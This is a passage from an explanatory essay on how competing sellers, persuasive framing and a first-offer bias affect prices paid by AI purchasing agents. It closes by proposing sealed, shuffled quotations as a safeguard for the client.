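Competition can leave sellers with little to gain from accurate knowledge of an agent's preferences. Suppose two suppliers sell the same coffee machine, which costs each of them $400 to supply, and the agent will pay at most $620. If the agent always buys the cheaper machine, each supplier gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $400, even if both know the agent's limit exactly.

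Framing weakens this protection but doesn't remove it. If one supplier's best-seller claim offsets a 13% price difference, that supplier can charge just under $452 while its rival charges $400. The client overpays by about $52 instead of $220. If the rival adds an equally effective claim, the advantage disappears. A marketplace badge is harder to match because the marketplace decides who gets it.

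Competition also works only if the agent compares offers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a study in which agents in a simulated marketplace, Magentic Marketplace, favoured the first proposal they received. Responding quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. A supplier that answers first could charge close to such an agent's limit, even if many rivals are preparing offers.

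The client's software can prevent this by collecting several sealed quotations before the agent sees any of them. It can then remove those above the ceiling, reduce the rest to fixed fields and shuffle them. This makes the purchase take longer, and if a rare machine has only one seller, the client has only the ceiling to rely on.
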